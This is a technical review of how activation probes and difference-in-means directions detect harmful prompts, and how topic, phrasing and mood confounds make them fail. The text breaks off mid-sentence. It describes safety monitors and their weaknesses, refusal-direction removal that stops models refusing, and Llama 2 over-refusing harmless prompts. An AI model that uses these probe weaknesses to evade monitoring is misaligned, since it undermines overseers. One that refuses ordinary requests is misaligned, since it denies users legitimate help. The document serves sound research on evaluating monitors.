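# Separating safety-related content from topic effects in language models' internal representations

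## How do prompt sets become measurements of a safety concept?

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. As it processes a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers. AI safety researchers examine these numbers to find out whether a model represents properties such as the harmfulness of a request or the fact that the model is being tested. They usually collect one set of prompts that has the property and another that lacks it, run the model on both, and look for a consistent difference in the numbers. Researchers use such differences to explain why models refuse requests, and some monitors use them to flag dangerous conversations.

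Two sets of prompts rarely differ in only one way. A set of harmful requests has many about weapons and hacking, while a set of harmless ones has many about emails and homework. A difference between the model's representations of the two sets may therefore come mostly from topic rather than harm.

### Activations, probes and scores

A model cuts text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, usually thousands of them, called the token's activation at that layer. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) writes each new activation as the sum of three terms: the activation from the previous layer, the output of an attention block, which brings in information from that token and the tokens before it, and the output of a small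 feed-forward network. Because attention in these models never draws on later tokens, the activation at the first token carries no information about the rest of the prompt, while the activation at the last token can carry information about all of it.

An experimenter has to pick a layer and a token position. Chat models wrap the user's instruction in a template that puts a few formatting markers after it. Zhao and colleagues took activations at both the last token of the instruction and the last marker, because their models refused fewer harmful instructions when the markers were missing. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied true and false statements, such as claims about which country a city is in, and took the activation at the closing punctuation. When they took it at the last word instead, the activations sometimes varied mainly with the word itself, and statements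 ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false.

Pooling avoids having to choose a single token. In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) average the activations of all the tokens in a text, which gives one list of numbers per layer regardless of the text's length. Every word affects this average, including alarming words, while an activation from the last token depends more on how the prompt ends.

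A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label, such as harmful or harmless, from a model's activations. Most probes in this literature are linear, meaning they multiply each number in the activation by a weight, add up the products and compare the total with a threshold. Researchers usually fit the weights to labelled examples with logistic regression.

A simpler way to get weights, which requires no fitting, is to subtract the average activation of one prompt set (μ⁻) from that of the other (μ⁺). Researchers call the result, θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, a difference in means. It has as many numbers as an activation, so it is a direction in the same space. To score a new prompt, researchers multiply its activation by the direction, number by number, and add up the products. According to *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026), researchers use the same method for refusal, truthfulness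 and evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested.

Most studies measure how well scores separate two sets by reporting the AUROC, the probability that a random positive example, such as a harmful prompt, scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a high value does not determine how many harmless prompts a working monitor would flag. Scores with an AUROC of 0.1 separate the sets as well as scores with an AUROC of 0.9, but the negative examples tend to score higher, so studies of evaluation awareness often report the largest distance from 0.5 that they find at any layer.

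### Four properties that can differ between prompt sets

*Representation Engineering* (2023), an influential early work on reading and controlling activations, borrowed its design from neuroimaging. In a neuroimaging experiment, volunteers perform an experimental task and a reference task, and researchers look for differences in the brain activity recorded during each. The paper uses prompts in place of tasks, so each prompt set is one condition of the experiment. As in neuroimaging, the reference condition should match the experimental one in everything except the thing under study.

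This requirement is hard to satisfy with prompts. Researchers can't assign harmfulness to a fixed sentence the way a medical trial randomly assigns patients to a treatment, because making a request harmful means changing its words. At least four properties can then change together.

Safety content is the property a study is meant to measure, such as whether a request is harmful. Topic is the prompt's subject matter, regardless of what the prompt asks about it. "How should I store a hunting rifle?" and "How do I get a rifle past airport security?" share a topic but differ in harmfulness.

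Surface form, which includes vocabulary, grammar, length and layout, can differ between prompt sets in ways that someone skimming them wouldn't notice. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that 84% of its harmful instructions ended in a word, against 19% of its harmless ones. This gap matters when the activation comes from the last token of the instruction, and it led the researchers to drop their harm direction as a point of comparison. Surface form can also confound studies of what a model knows. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) lists a question's year, domain, length and keywords as features that a probe could detect instead of the model's knowledge. Its remedy is to train a second classifier on those features alone and credit the activations only with the accuracy they add beyond it.

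The model's upcoming behaviour is easy to overlook because the researcher has only fed in a prompt. But the model starts its reply from the activation at the end of that prompt, so if it is about to refuse, the activation probably already contains some trace of the refusal. Harmfulness and refusal usually go together, though a model can answer a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. For example, when asked where to buy a can of coke, the original Llama 2 chat model replied with a warning about illegal substances.

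### The standard prompt sets

That exchange comes from *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a collection of 250 harmless prompts that use words similar to those in unsafe ones. The prompts fall into ten types of 25 each, including words with two meanings, figures of speech, violence in video games and questions about history. For contrast, XSTest adds 200 unsafe prompts, made by changing the safe ones as little as possible, so that killing a Python process (stopping a computer program) becomes killing a person. Llama 2, with its original instructions, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts. XSTest therefore includes many harmless prompts that contain alarming words, and some that models even refuse.

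The usual source of harmful prompts is AdvBench, a set of about 500 harmful instructions on themes such as cybercrime, threats and misinformation, generated by an uncensored language model. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced the dataset to test whether an automatically constructed suffix could make safety-trained models comply with requests they would otherwise reliably refuse. Blatant requests suited that test, but they are less suitable for measuring a concept, as Golchin and Wetter (2026) show in *Intent Laundering* by examining the text. Phrases such as "without getting caught" and "step-by-step instructions" recur throughout AdvBench and a similar collection called HarmBench. More than 45% of AdvBench prompts have a near-identical partner at a similarity threshold of 0.95. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of the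 prompts are unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. An average over AdvBench therefore covers far fewer distinct requests than the dataset's size suggests, and it also reflects the repeated phrasing.

Harmless prompts usually come from Alpaca, a set of 52,000 ordinary instructions. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) built it to train a cheap model to follow instructions. They started from 175 examples written by people and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generate the rest for less than $500. AdvBench and Alpaca came from different models and served different purposes, and nobody designed them to be compared in one experiment.

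Researchers paired harmful and harmless prompt sets for convenience. *Representation Engineering* had already compared 64 AdvBench instructions with 64 harmless ones from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, and the resulting direction classified over 90% of held-out instructions correctly. In the same month, Marks and Tegmark argued for using the difference in means as a probe. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) then combined the two ideas, and many others built on the result. Arditi and colleagues ran 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, on equal numbers of harmful and harmless instructions. They stored the activations at the last token position and subtracted one set's mean from the other's at every layer. In each model they found one direction whose removal from the activations stopped the model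 from refusing harmful instructions. Adding the same direction, which is known as steering, made the model refuse harmless ones.

Other researchers reused both the method and the data. Zhao and colleagues use Alpaca for their harmless prompts because Arditi's team had done so, and they take harmful ones from AdvBench and two similar collections. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, dispute that one direction covers every kind of refusal, but the subtraction remains in use. For example, *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) computes its directions from harmful and harmless means. *INSEP* (2026), which describes a defence against people who strip refusal out of a model, draws its harmful and benign prompts independently and labels Alpaca "topically distant" in its list of data.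 Its researchers also tried benign prompts with content matched to the harmful ones, but Alpaca did better when they compared the options experimentally. Performance is a fair criterion for choosing data to train a defence, but a researcher who wants to know what a direction represents has more reason to worry about the distance in topic.

### A worked example

Suppose activations had only two coordinates, harm and topic. The harm coordinate is 1 if the request is harmful and 0 if not. The topic coordinate is 3 if the prompt concerns weapons and 0 otherwise. In the harmful set 90% of the prompts concern weapons, and in the harmless set 10% do. The average activation is then (1, 2.7) for the harmful set, because 90% of 3 is 2.7, and (0, 0.3) for the harmless set. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives the direction (1, 2.4), whose topic coordinate is more than twice its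 harm coordinate.

A harmless question about weapons has the activation (0, 3) and scores 0 × 1 + 3 × 2.4 = 7.2. A harmful request on another subject has the activation (1, 0) and scores only 1, so the harmless question is wrongly ranked as more harmful. If weapons prompts made up 50% of both sets, the means would be (1, 1.5) and (0, 1.5), and the direction would be (1, 0). The harmful request would then score 1 and the harmless question 0.

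| Prompt | Activation | Score with 90% and 10% weapons | Score with 50% in both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, weapons | (1, 3) | 8.2 | 1 |
| Harmless, weapons | (0, 3) | 7.2 | 0 |
| Harmful, other subject | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Harmless, other subject | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Testing the faulty direction on new prompts from the same two sources would hardly reveal the problem, because its AUROC there is 0.99. It misranks only the pairs that combine a harmless weapons question with a harmful request on another subject, and these are 1% of all pairs. A direction that contained only topic would still reach 0.90. On a test set of only harmless weapons questions and harmful requests on other subjects, the faulty direction's AUROC is 0.

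Interventions can mislead in the same way. Steering with the direction (1, 2.4) raises the harm coordinate along with the topic coordinate, so it could well produce refusals. Removing the direction means subtracting the part of the activation that lies along it. This lowers the harm coordinate from 1 to about −0.2 for a harmful weapons request, but only to 0.85 for a harmful request on another subject. The removal would therefore look successful on a test set in which nine out of ten harmful prompts concern weapons.

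A fitted classifier would do better in this simple example, because the harm coordinate separates the two sets perfectly and logistic regression would rely on it. Real activations are noisier. If the harm coordinate varied around its proper value with a standard deviation of 1, the best-fitting logistic regression would weight harm and topic in the ratio 1 to 1.46, because topic also helps predict which set a prompt came from. The harmless weapons question would again score higher, by about 4.4 to 1.

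The general rule is that the difference in means adds up every property whose average differs between the sets. If an activation is a sum of properties, each with its own vector, then

direction = Σ (average of the property in one set − its average in the other) × vector of the property

with the sum running over all properties, including those that the researcher never thought of. A property enters in proportion to the gap in its average and to the length of its vector. Had the weapons coordinate been 1 instead of 3, the direction would have been (1, 0.8), and the harmful request would have scored just above the harmless weapons question, 1 to 0.8.

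The rule also explains when the method works. Marks and Tegmark consider a second feature that varies independently of truth, so its average is the same among true and false statements. The difference in means then recovers the truth direction, even where logistic regression gives a different direction because the two features' vectors are not at right angles. The same condition applies to experiments on persuasion and conversation. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) shows that comparing rude messages with polite ones, for example, isolates the effect of rudeness only if the messages' other influential features are independent of rudeness. Otherwise the comparison contains an extra term, which the paper calls bundling bias.

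The topic component cancels whenever weapons prompts make up the same share of both sets, whether that share is 50% or 80%. Random sampling is an unreliable way to equalise the shares when the sets are small. If a researcher draws 32 prompts for each set from sources that are half about weapons, the two shares will typically differ by about 12 percentage points. In the example, that is enough to put a topic component of about 0.37 back into the direction. If the harmful set happens to have the larger share, a harmless weapons question again scores slightly above a harmful request on another subject. Deliberate matching avoids this, but only for the properties that someone has matched. Equal shares of weapons prompts don't balance sentence endings or stock phrases. Whether the model will refuse or answer is even harder to balance, because a well-trained model refuses nearly everything in one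 set and answers nearly everything in the other, so researchers have to search for exceptions.

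## What does a probe learn from harmful and harmless prompts?

Probes trained on large, varied prompt sets often detect harmful requests well. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) ran the open model Llama 3.1 8B on three safety datasets and trained a small neural network on the last layer's activation at the last token. This probe's F1 scores were 99.1% on WildJailbreak, 82.7% on BeaverTails and 83.5% on AEGIS 2.0. F1 combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that the probe flags. WildGuard, a separate 7-billion-parameter model built to detect harmful content, scores 81.9% on AEGIS 2.0. The probe ran in under a millisecond.

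The 99.1% is less impressive than it looks because the test prompts were so similar to the training prompts. WildJailbreak contains many prompts that disguise a harmful request, but Khatri and colleagues used only its roughly 100,000 plain ones. They tested on a random tenth of these and trained on most of the rest, so any wording patterns that distinguished the harmful prompts in training also distinguished them in the test. The experiment also doesn't support their conclusion that models store safety information in "linearly separable form", because the classifier was a six-layer nonlinear network.

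Jiao and colleagues select the most informative coordinates at every layer, not just the last, and feed them all to one classifier. Its F1 averaged between 85.6% and 86.7% across seven benchmarks, depending on the underlying model, though the training data included other examples from the same benchmarks. On an eighth benchmark, consisting of models' written reasoning, the classifier again did better than dedicated guard models, by 11.2 points on average for models with 8 billion parameters. Jiao and colleagues infer that it captures general safety features instead of memorised surface patterns. They may be right, but guard models can rely on surface patterns too, so outperforming them doesn't prove this.

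### From familiar to unfamiliar prompts

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that probes for malicious prompts mostly learn superficial patterns. They collected seven sets of malicious prompts, including AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, and four benign sets: the instruction collections Alpaca and Dolly, and two sets of factual questions. They took up to 500 prompts from each set and used seven models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Like Khatri and colleagues, they used the last layer's activation at the last token. Their probe was a support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples on either side.

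When Wang and colleagues trained on 80% of one malicious and one benign set and tested on the remaining 20%, accuracy consistently exceeded 98%. They then trained on Alpaca plus one malicious set and tested on prompts from other sources. The accuracies for Llama 3.1 8B, in percent, were:

| Malicious training set | Familiar data | Dolly | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
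| ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.2 | 7.5 | 15.2 |

Dolly is entirely benign, while HarmBench and AdvBench are entirely malicious, so a score of 15.2% means the probe missed about 85% of AdvBench. Larger models did no better. The probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions for the 70-billion-parameter Llama caught 0.4% of AdvBench, or two prompts in 500.

A probe can fail this badly and still rank prompts correctly. Suppose every AdvBench prompt scores just below the boundary and every Dolly prompt scores far below it. The probe then misses all of AdvBench, although the AUROC between the two sets is 1. Wang and colleagues report only accuracy, so we can't tell from their figures whether the boundary is misplaced or the direction is useless. Boundaries can be misplaced. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest and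 tested them on OR-Bench, which contains both toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound dangerous. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic ones in OR-Bench, even though the AUROC on OR-Bench was between 0.67 and 0.84. Anyone running a monitor has to choose a threshold in advance, so the distinction is of little help to them, but it matters for claims about what a model represents.

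Training on more sources seems to help. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts and held out one whole dataset at a time. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B detected 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench. Its overall AUROC was 0.912, compared with 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets. Fomin also trained a classifier that identified a prompt's source dataset from the activation with 89% accuracy. Eleven of the datasets were wholly malicious or wholly benign, so identifying one of these was enough to determine the label. That can't be the full explanation, because a gap of 12.5 percentage points remained among five datasets that contained both classes.

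Good transfer to a new dataset is weak evidence that a probe detects harm unless the new prompts also differ in wording from the training prompts. In *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026), a linear probe trained on JailbreakBench flagged all 520 AdvBench prompts and 398 of the 400 in HarmBench. But most prompts in JailbreakBench and AdvBench use direct verbs such as "make" and "create", so shared wording could account for much of this success. Another detector in the same study missed five HarmBench prompts, three of them about copyright, a category that lacks those verbs.

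### Word counts as a baseline

Training a second classifier on the text alone can show whether activations add anything. Wang and colleagues used naive Bayes, which counts how often each word, or each run of two or three words, occurs in the malicious and benign training prompts. It then classifies a new prompt by combining the evidence from the prompt's words. On familiar data, its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and exceeded 95% for most pairs of datasets, close to the probes' results.

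If word counts separate harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly, a probe's high accuracy on those prompts is no evidence that it uses anything beyond vocabulary. But the probe doesn't necessarily use vocabulary, even if it agrees with a word-count classifier on nearly every prompt. Any two classifiers that are each right on 99% of prompts must agree on at least 98% of them, even if they rely on different features.

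Test sets are more informative when word counts do poorly on them. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that text-only classifiers did well on some standard safety benchmarks, especially when the same distinctive keywords occurred in training and test prompts. They did much worse when the researchers held keywords out of training or matched the vocabulary of the two classes. On OR-Bench, Tsatsos's best text-only classifier used sequences of three to five characters and had an AUROC of 0.640. Probes on four models, with the same training data and test prompts, had AUROCs of 0.669, 0.702, 0.747 and 0.840. The activations added between 0.03 and 0.20, depending on the model.

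### Keeping the sentence and replacing the object

Wang and colleagues then tried to separate harmful content from the way prompts are phrased. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite the malicious prompts, replacing harmful terms with harmless ones while preserving grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They had trained the probes on the original malicious prompts and ordinary benign ones, and they tested them on these "cleaned" versions.

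The correct label for a cleaned prompt is benign, so accuracy on these prompts is the share that the probe classified as benign. For Llama 3.1 8B, with Alpaca as the benign training set, accuracy on AdvBench fell from 99.5% on the original data to 20.6% on the cleaned prompts, so the probe flagged nearly 80% of the prompts even after the harmful content was removed. On JailbreakBench it flagged 91%. A prediction in the paper is confusing, because it says a probe that really understood harm would do worse on cleaned prompts. That would be true only if they still counted as malicious, and the next experiment makes sense only if they count as benign.

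In that experiment, GPT-4o paraphrased the cleaned prompts, keeping their harmless meaning but changing the sentence structure and the typical instruction phrases. Accuracy mostly recovered:

| Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy in percent | Original | Cleaned | Cleaned and paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| HarmBench | 99.3 | 21.0 | 98.0 |

The recovery was less complete for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma, at 82.7% on AdvBench.

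These results are strong evidence that the probes depended on phrasing, but not of a topic confound. Replacing a bomb with bread in a prompt changes the topic as well as the harmfulness, so a probe that relied on topic would have classified the cleaned prompts correctly. The probes instead responded to the sentence frame, which the rewriting preserved. Nothing in their training discouraged this, since the benign examples came from Alpaca or Dolly and few would have been phrased like AdvBench prompts.

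Wang and colleagues also don't report what happens when GPT-4o paraphrases the original harmful prompts. If the probes classified those paraphrases as benign too, they were detecting almost nothing but phrasing; if they classified them as harmful, they were using both phrasing and content. Without that comparison, the 96% could come from a probe that classifies any paraphrase as benign. A probe might do so because an earlier OpenAI model wrote the Alpaca prompts, so GPT-4o's paraphrases may resemble them in style. Wang and colleagues also told GPT-4o to use similar-sounding replacements and suggested "lauder clothes" for "launder money", so some cleaned prompts are probably nonsense.

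The last main experiment used the safe half of XSTest, which consists of harmless questions containing alarming words. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these prompts. Wang and colleagues attribute this to trigger words, although probes trained on XSTest separate its safe and unsafe prompts much better. The paper gives no false-positive rate for similar questions without alarming words, so it's hard to know how many of the false positives the words caused. As a rough comparison, the probes that Tsatsos trained flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts at their default threshold, and at most 3% of Alpaca prompts.

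### What the activations may still contain

A classifier's mistakes show which cues it used, but the activations may contain others. Wang and colleagues followed earlier detection studies in probing the last layer. That is an awkward place to look for meaning because the model is about to use the activation to predict the next token, so they repeated one transfer test, from BeaverTailsEval to AdvBench, at other layers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe caught 23.3% of AdvBench prompts at the first layer, 31.7% at a middle layer and 41.7% at the last. For the Gemma and Qwen models, the probe did slightly better at the middle layer than at the last, but it never caught more than 46% there.

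Accuracy on familiar data was between 94% and 98% even at the first layer, where the last token's activation contains little information about the rest of the prompt. Surface cues, possibly including the final token itself, must be enough to separate these datasets.

The layer check left the token position unchanged, but position can greatly affect detection. In Fomin's experiments, moving the position from the last token of the user's message to the last formatting marker before the reply raised detection of HarmBench from 43% to 65%. The same change lowered detection of a dataset of attacks hidden in emails from 71% to 29%. No single position was best for every dataset.

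Other changes made little difference. On Gemma, logistic regression and a small neural network did as poorly on cleaned prompts as the support vector machine, with accuracies of 23% to 30%. Wang and colleagues also compared chat models with their base models to see whether safety training made the internal representations more useful to the probe. They describe the chat models as marginally better on unfamiliar data, but only Gemma's was. For Llama and Qwen, the base model's probe detected slightly more of the AdvBench prompts.

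Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models directly whether each prompt was malicious. The models answered correctly for 96.5% to 99.8% of AdvBench and HarmBench prompts and for almost all Alpaca and Dolly prompts. The researchers conclude that the models understand harmfulness and that the probes are at fault. That conclusion would have better support if the models had also judged the cleaned prompts correctly, but they were tested only on the originals, where vocabulary and phrasing could have helped them too.

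Asking for a classification also changes the model's activations. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) followed each user message with a short instruction to classify the input and trained the probe on the activation at the end of that instruction. This raised the average AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B by 3.8 points across nine held-out datasets. An instruction to sort inputs into "A" and "B", with no mention of malice, raised it by 3.6 points, while an irrelevant sentence about the ocean had no effect. The request to classify evidently makes the activations easier to separate, whatever the categories are. David and Fomin say they don't claim that their probe detects actual harmfulness.

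Wang and colleagues also plotted the activations along the few directions in which they varied most, and the malicious prompts clustered with their cleaned versions. They infer that the representations mainly reflect the prompts' structure. This fairly describes the largest differences between prompts, but the plot would leave out any harm signal along a direction with much less variation.

### Grammatical mood and language

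Phrasing includes grammatical mood, such as whether a prompt is a command or a question. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) took 100 harmful and 100 related but harmless commands from JailbreakBench and rewrote each in seven other forms, such as conditionals, passives and questions in different tenses. They trained a simple probe on 70% of the commands, using activations averaged over all tokens. It classified about 70% of the remaining commands correctly, and did about as well on the other seven forms of the same prompts. This suggests a harm signal that doesn't depend on mood, but the evidence is modest, since guessing would give 50% and each test set had only about 60 prompts.

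Refusal was more sensitive to grammatical mood. Klerings and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many separate features, to look for grammatical features that influence refusal in a small Gemma 2 model. They found one that responds to commands. Strengthening it made the model refuse every harmful non-command it had previously answered, and between 49% and 66% of the harmless ones. Strengthening randomly chosen features changed only 18% of the harmful cases. The training data may explain the connection, because commands made up 59% to 87% of the prompts in three open datasets used to turn base models into assistants, depending on the dataset and training stage.

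Mood can therefore affect a measurement in two ways. If a study compares AdvBench, which consists of commands, with a set of factual questions, mood alone nearly identifies the class. If the study's direction picks up the model's upcoming refusal, mood can affect the score even when the harmfulness stays the same. Comparing AdvBench with Alpaca avoids most of the first problem, because Alpaca also consists largely of commands. The probe that failed to transfer from ForbiddenQuestions to AdvBench can't have relied only on mood, flagging questions and ignoring commands, because it correctly classified 94% of Dolly as harmless, and Dolly also contains many questions.

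The language of a prompt can also become mixed with safety signals. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) translated questions about hazardous uses of technology into seven languages and ran all eight versions through a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model. At each layer, they picked the five features that best predicted a harmful response and the five that best identified the language, then measured how closely the directions of the two sets aligned, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. In the late layers, the average was 0.30 for Llama and 0.34 for Qwen, while Gemma's values were around 0.1. The labels describe the model's response, not the prompt, so these features may reflect whether the model will comply more than whether it recognises harm.

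The overlap affected which language a model answered in. When Upadhyaya and Sikdar replaced the harm features for Vietnamese with those for Chinese while the models were answering Vietnamese prompts, Llama continued in Vietnamese, but Qwen's share of lines in Vietnamese fell by 61 percentage points. The two languages' harm features were much more alike in Qwen than in Llama, and they also overlapped with Qwen's language features.

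How well a probe separates harmful prompts from difficult harmless ones also depends on the language. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) tested English-trained probes in other languages. With harmless prompts from an unrelated source, the probes seemed to work even in languages with little training text. When the researchers instead used harmless prompts from XSTest that resembled the harmful ones on the surface, the AUROC for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell by 0.003 in English, 0.017 in other widely used languages, and 0.276 in the languages with the least training text.

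## What happens when both prompts share a topic?

Wang and colleagues changed a sentence's topic from a bomb to bread and kept the rest of the wording. The opposite test compares two requests about the same topic, one harmful and one harmless. If a probe still scores the harmful request higher, topic can't explain the difference.

Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, ran this test on five open models with 450 matched pairs. The probes usually scored the harmful request above its harmless partner, but most would still have been useless as filters because nearly every request on a sensitive topic, harmful or not, scored above the threshold.

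### How to make a matched pair

Schwarz had language models draft the pairs, instructing them to give both requests the same concrete topic and a similar structure but different actions. One request might ask for help analysing a malicious program during an authorised response to an attack, and the other for help adapting that program for unauthorised use. For the main set of 70 pairs, a Qwen model wrote 140 candidates, two for each place in the set, with 20 to 38 words per request. Schwarz reviewed them all by hand, at first without knowing which request was meant to be harmful, and accepted 132 unchanged. The other 380 pairs form three sets. Schwarz had already measured activations on earlier versions of those, so the set of 70 is the cleaner test.

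A request counts as harmful if carrying it out would materially enable or cause harm. Dangerous vocabulary alone doesn't make a request harmful, and requests to analyse, translate, moderate or defend against harmful material count as harmless. If the action or its target is unclear, the request gets neither label.

This procedure keeps the topic, length and some of the structure roughly constant, but the wording has to change for the action to change. GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, later assessed every pair twice, once in each order. It rated the two requests as sharing a topic in 93% of these assessments, but a structure in only 72%. It also agreed with Schwarz's labels for 94% of the 900 individual requests. Dropping the pairs with labels it disagreed with changed no AUROC on the matched pairs by more than 0.023. The results therefore don't seem to depend on a few disputed labels, although no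 second person checked the labels.

No such design can capture real authorisation. Schwarz writes the correct label as H = h(T, I, C), a function of the text, the user's intent and the context, which includes the user's role and permissions. The probe has access only to the text, and anyone can type that they have permission. If a company's security team and a thief send the same words, the correct labels may differ, but no probe that reads only the prompt can tell the two apart.

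### Good ranking with an unusable threshold

For each model, Schwarz computed a difference in means from 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts. Schwarz used another 100 of each to choose the layer and set the threshold at the fifth percentile of the harmful scores, so that about 95% of AdvBench prompts would exceed it. The direction, layer and threshold then stayed fixed. The AUROC was between 0.996 and 0.999 on the remaining 320 AdvBench prompts and the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest, but between 0.701 and 0.860 on the 70 matched pairs.

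| Model | AUROC, AdvBench and XSTest | AUROC, matched pairs | Pairs ranked correctly (of 70) | Harmful requests caught (of 70) | Harmless requests blocked (of 70) | Threshold error | Schwarz's criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B* | 0.998 | 0.701 | 58 | 70 | 69 | 0.329 | met |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 62 | 69 | 69 | 0.329 | met |
| Qwen 2.5 7B* | 0.999 | 0.812 | 65 | 66 | 57 | 0.229 | mixed |
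| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 65 | 70 | 68 | 0.286 | met |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 65 | 66 | 48 | 0.229 | mixed |

*Versions that other developers had modified to stop them refusing.

The results in the Llama row look contradictory because its columns measure different things. Pair ranking compares each harmful request only with its own partner, and the harmful one scored higher in 58 of 70 pairs, or 83%. The AUROC compares each harmful request with all 70 harmless ones, and the harmful one scored higher in about 70% of those 4,900 comparisons. The threshold compares each score with a fixed number, which all 70 harmful requests and 69 of the harmless ones exceeded.

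The faulty direction from the earlier worked example behaves the same way. The harmful request outscores the harmless one by 8.2 to 7.2 on weapons and by 1 to 0 on another subject, so pair ranking is perfect. But the harmful request on the other subject scores below the harmless weapons question, so the AUROC is only 0.75. Any threshold low enough to catch both harmful requests also blocks the harmless weapons question.

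Schwarz measured how much moving the threshold could help. The probe was left unchanged, and the best threshold for four fifths of the pairs was tested on the remaining fifth, repeating the process until every fifth had been tested. The threshold error is the average of the share of harmful requests missed and the share of harmless ones blocked, so guessing gives 0.5. Llama's threshold error was 0.329, or 46 mistakes in 140 requests, compared with 69 mistakes at the original threshold. A badly placed threshold therefore explained some of the mistakes, but most came from overlap between the scores of harmful and harmless requests. Fourteen of Llama's harmless requests scored above its median harmful one.

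When Schwarz gave each harmful request a new harmless partner from the same broad category, Llama's pair ranking fell from 0.829 to 0.712, close to its AUROC. The overlap therefore seems to come partly from the specifics of each request, which change scores a good deal. Comparing original partners cancels some of that variation. The drop was clear in four models and borderline in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen.

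Topic may not be the only reason the harmless requests scored so high. For each coordinate of the activation, Schwarz took the largest value at any token of the prompt. Adding words can raise that maximum but never lower it, and the matched requests, at 20 to 38 words, are much longer than most XSTest questions. If larger values happen to raise the score along the direction, length alone would make these requests score higher. One check on the larger Qwen suggests that this effect is small, because adding tokens by putting spaces between the letters of common function words barely changed the results. Scoring harmless everyday requests of the same length would be a better test.

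Schwarz uses the term "Entanglement Wall" only for a probe that meets several criteria fixed in advance. Its AUROC must be at least 0.95 on AdvBench and XSTest and fall by more than 0.10 on the matched pairs, its pair ranking must exceed 0.50, and its threshold error must exceed 0.20. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval must satisfy each of these. The probe must also fail in practice, for instance by blocking more than 20% of the matched harmless requests. The probes for Llama and the two Mistral models met every criterion. The evidence for both Qwens was mixed because their threshold error could have been as low as 0.171, and for the larger one the fall in AUROC could have been as small as 0.086. These cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary, and even the better Qwen probe blocked 48 of 70 legitimate requests. Only one of the two refusal-modified models met the criteria, so that modification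 doesn't seem to decide the outcome.

The three other sets of pairs gave similar results, with AUROCs 0.165 to 0.344 lower than on AdvBench and XSTest. The first version of *The Entanglement Wall*, from July 2026, reported AUROCs of 0.656 to 0.819 on an earlier selection of 70 pairs and 0.590 to 0.690 on a collection of 163. The AUROC depends on who or what selected the pairs, but the fall was large each time.

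### Other probes and other training data

A difference in means is a crude probe, so Schwarz also fitted logistic regression, a support vector machine with a curved boundary and a small neural network to the same activations, setting their thresholds by the same 95% rule. These classifiers blocked far fewer harmless requests, between none and 21%, but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. The logistic regression probe for Llama, for example, blocked 5 harmless requests and caught 37 harmful ones.

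Logistic regression ranked requests better than the difference in means, with AUROCs of 0.799 to 0.893. Once Schwarz chose the threshold for logistic regression on matched pairs, its error was between 0.164 and 0.186 for four of the models, so these four might well not have met the criteria for a wall. The error for Llama was 0.300. A "whitened" probe, which adjusts for how activations ordinarily vary, also did much better than the difference in means. The wall is therefore better understood as a property of a particular probe and its training data than of a model.

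Training on matched pairs nearly removed the problem. Schwarz did this for Llama, Mistral 7B and the smaller Qwen, keeping both prompts of each pair together in either the training or the test data. The AUROC was between 0.980 and 0.995. Classifiers trained on the set of 70 also worked on the sets of 120 and 217, with AUROCs of 0.930 to 0.982. The comparison isn't clean, because these classifiers used the activation at the last token of the request instead of a maximum over all tokens, and the prompts were in chat format. Still, a gain this large makes it hard to argue that the activations lack the information.

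It would be natural to conclude that the right training data had uncovered the model's own understanding of harm. But Schwarz also trained classifiers on the text alone, using counts of words or short character sequences, and they improved even more:

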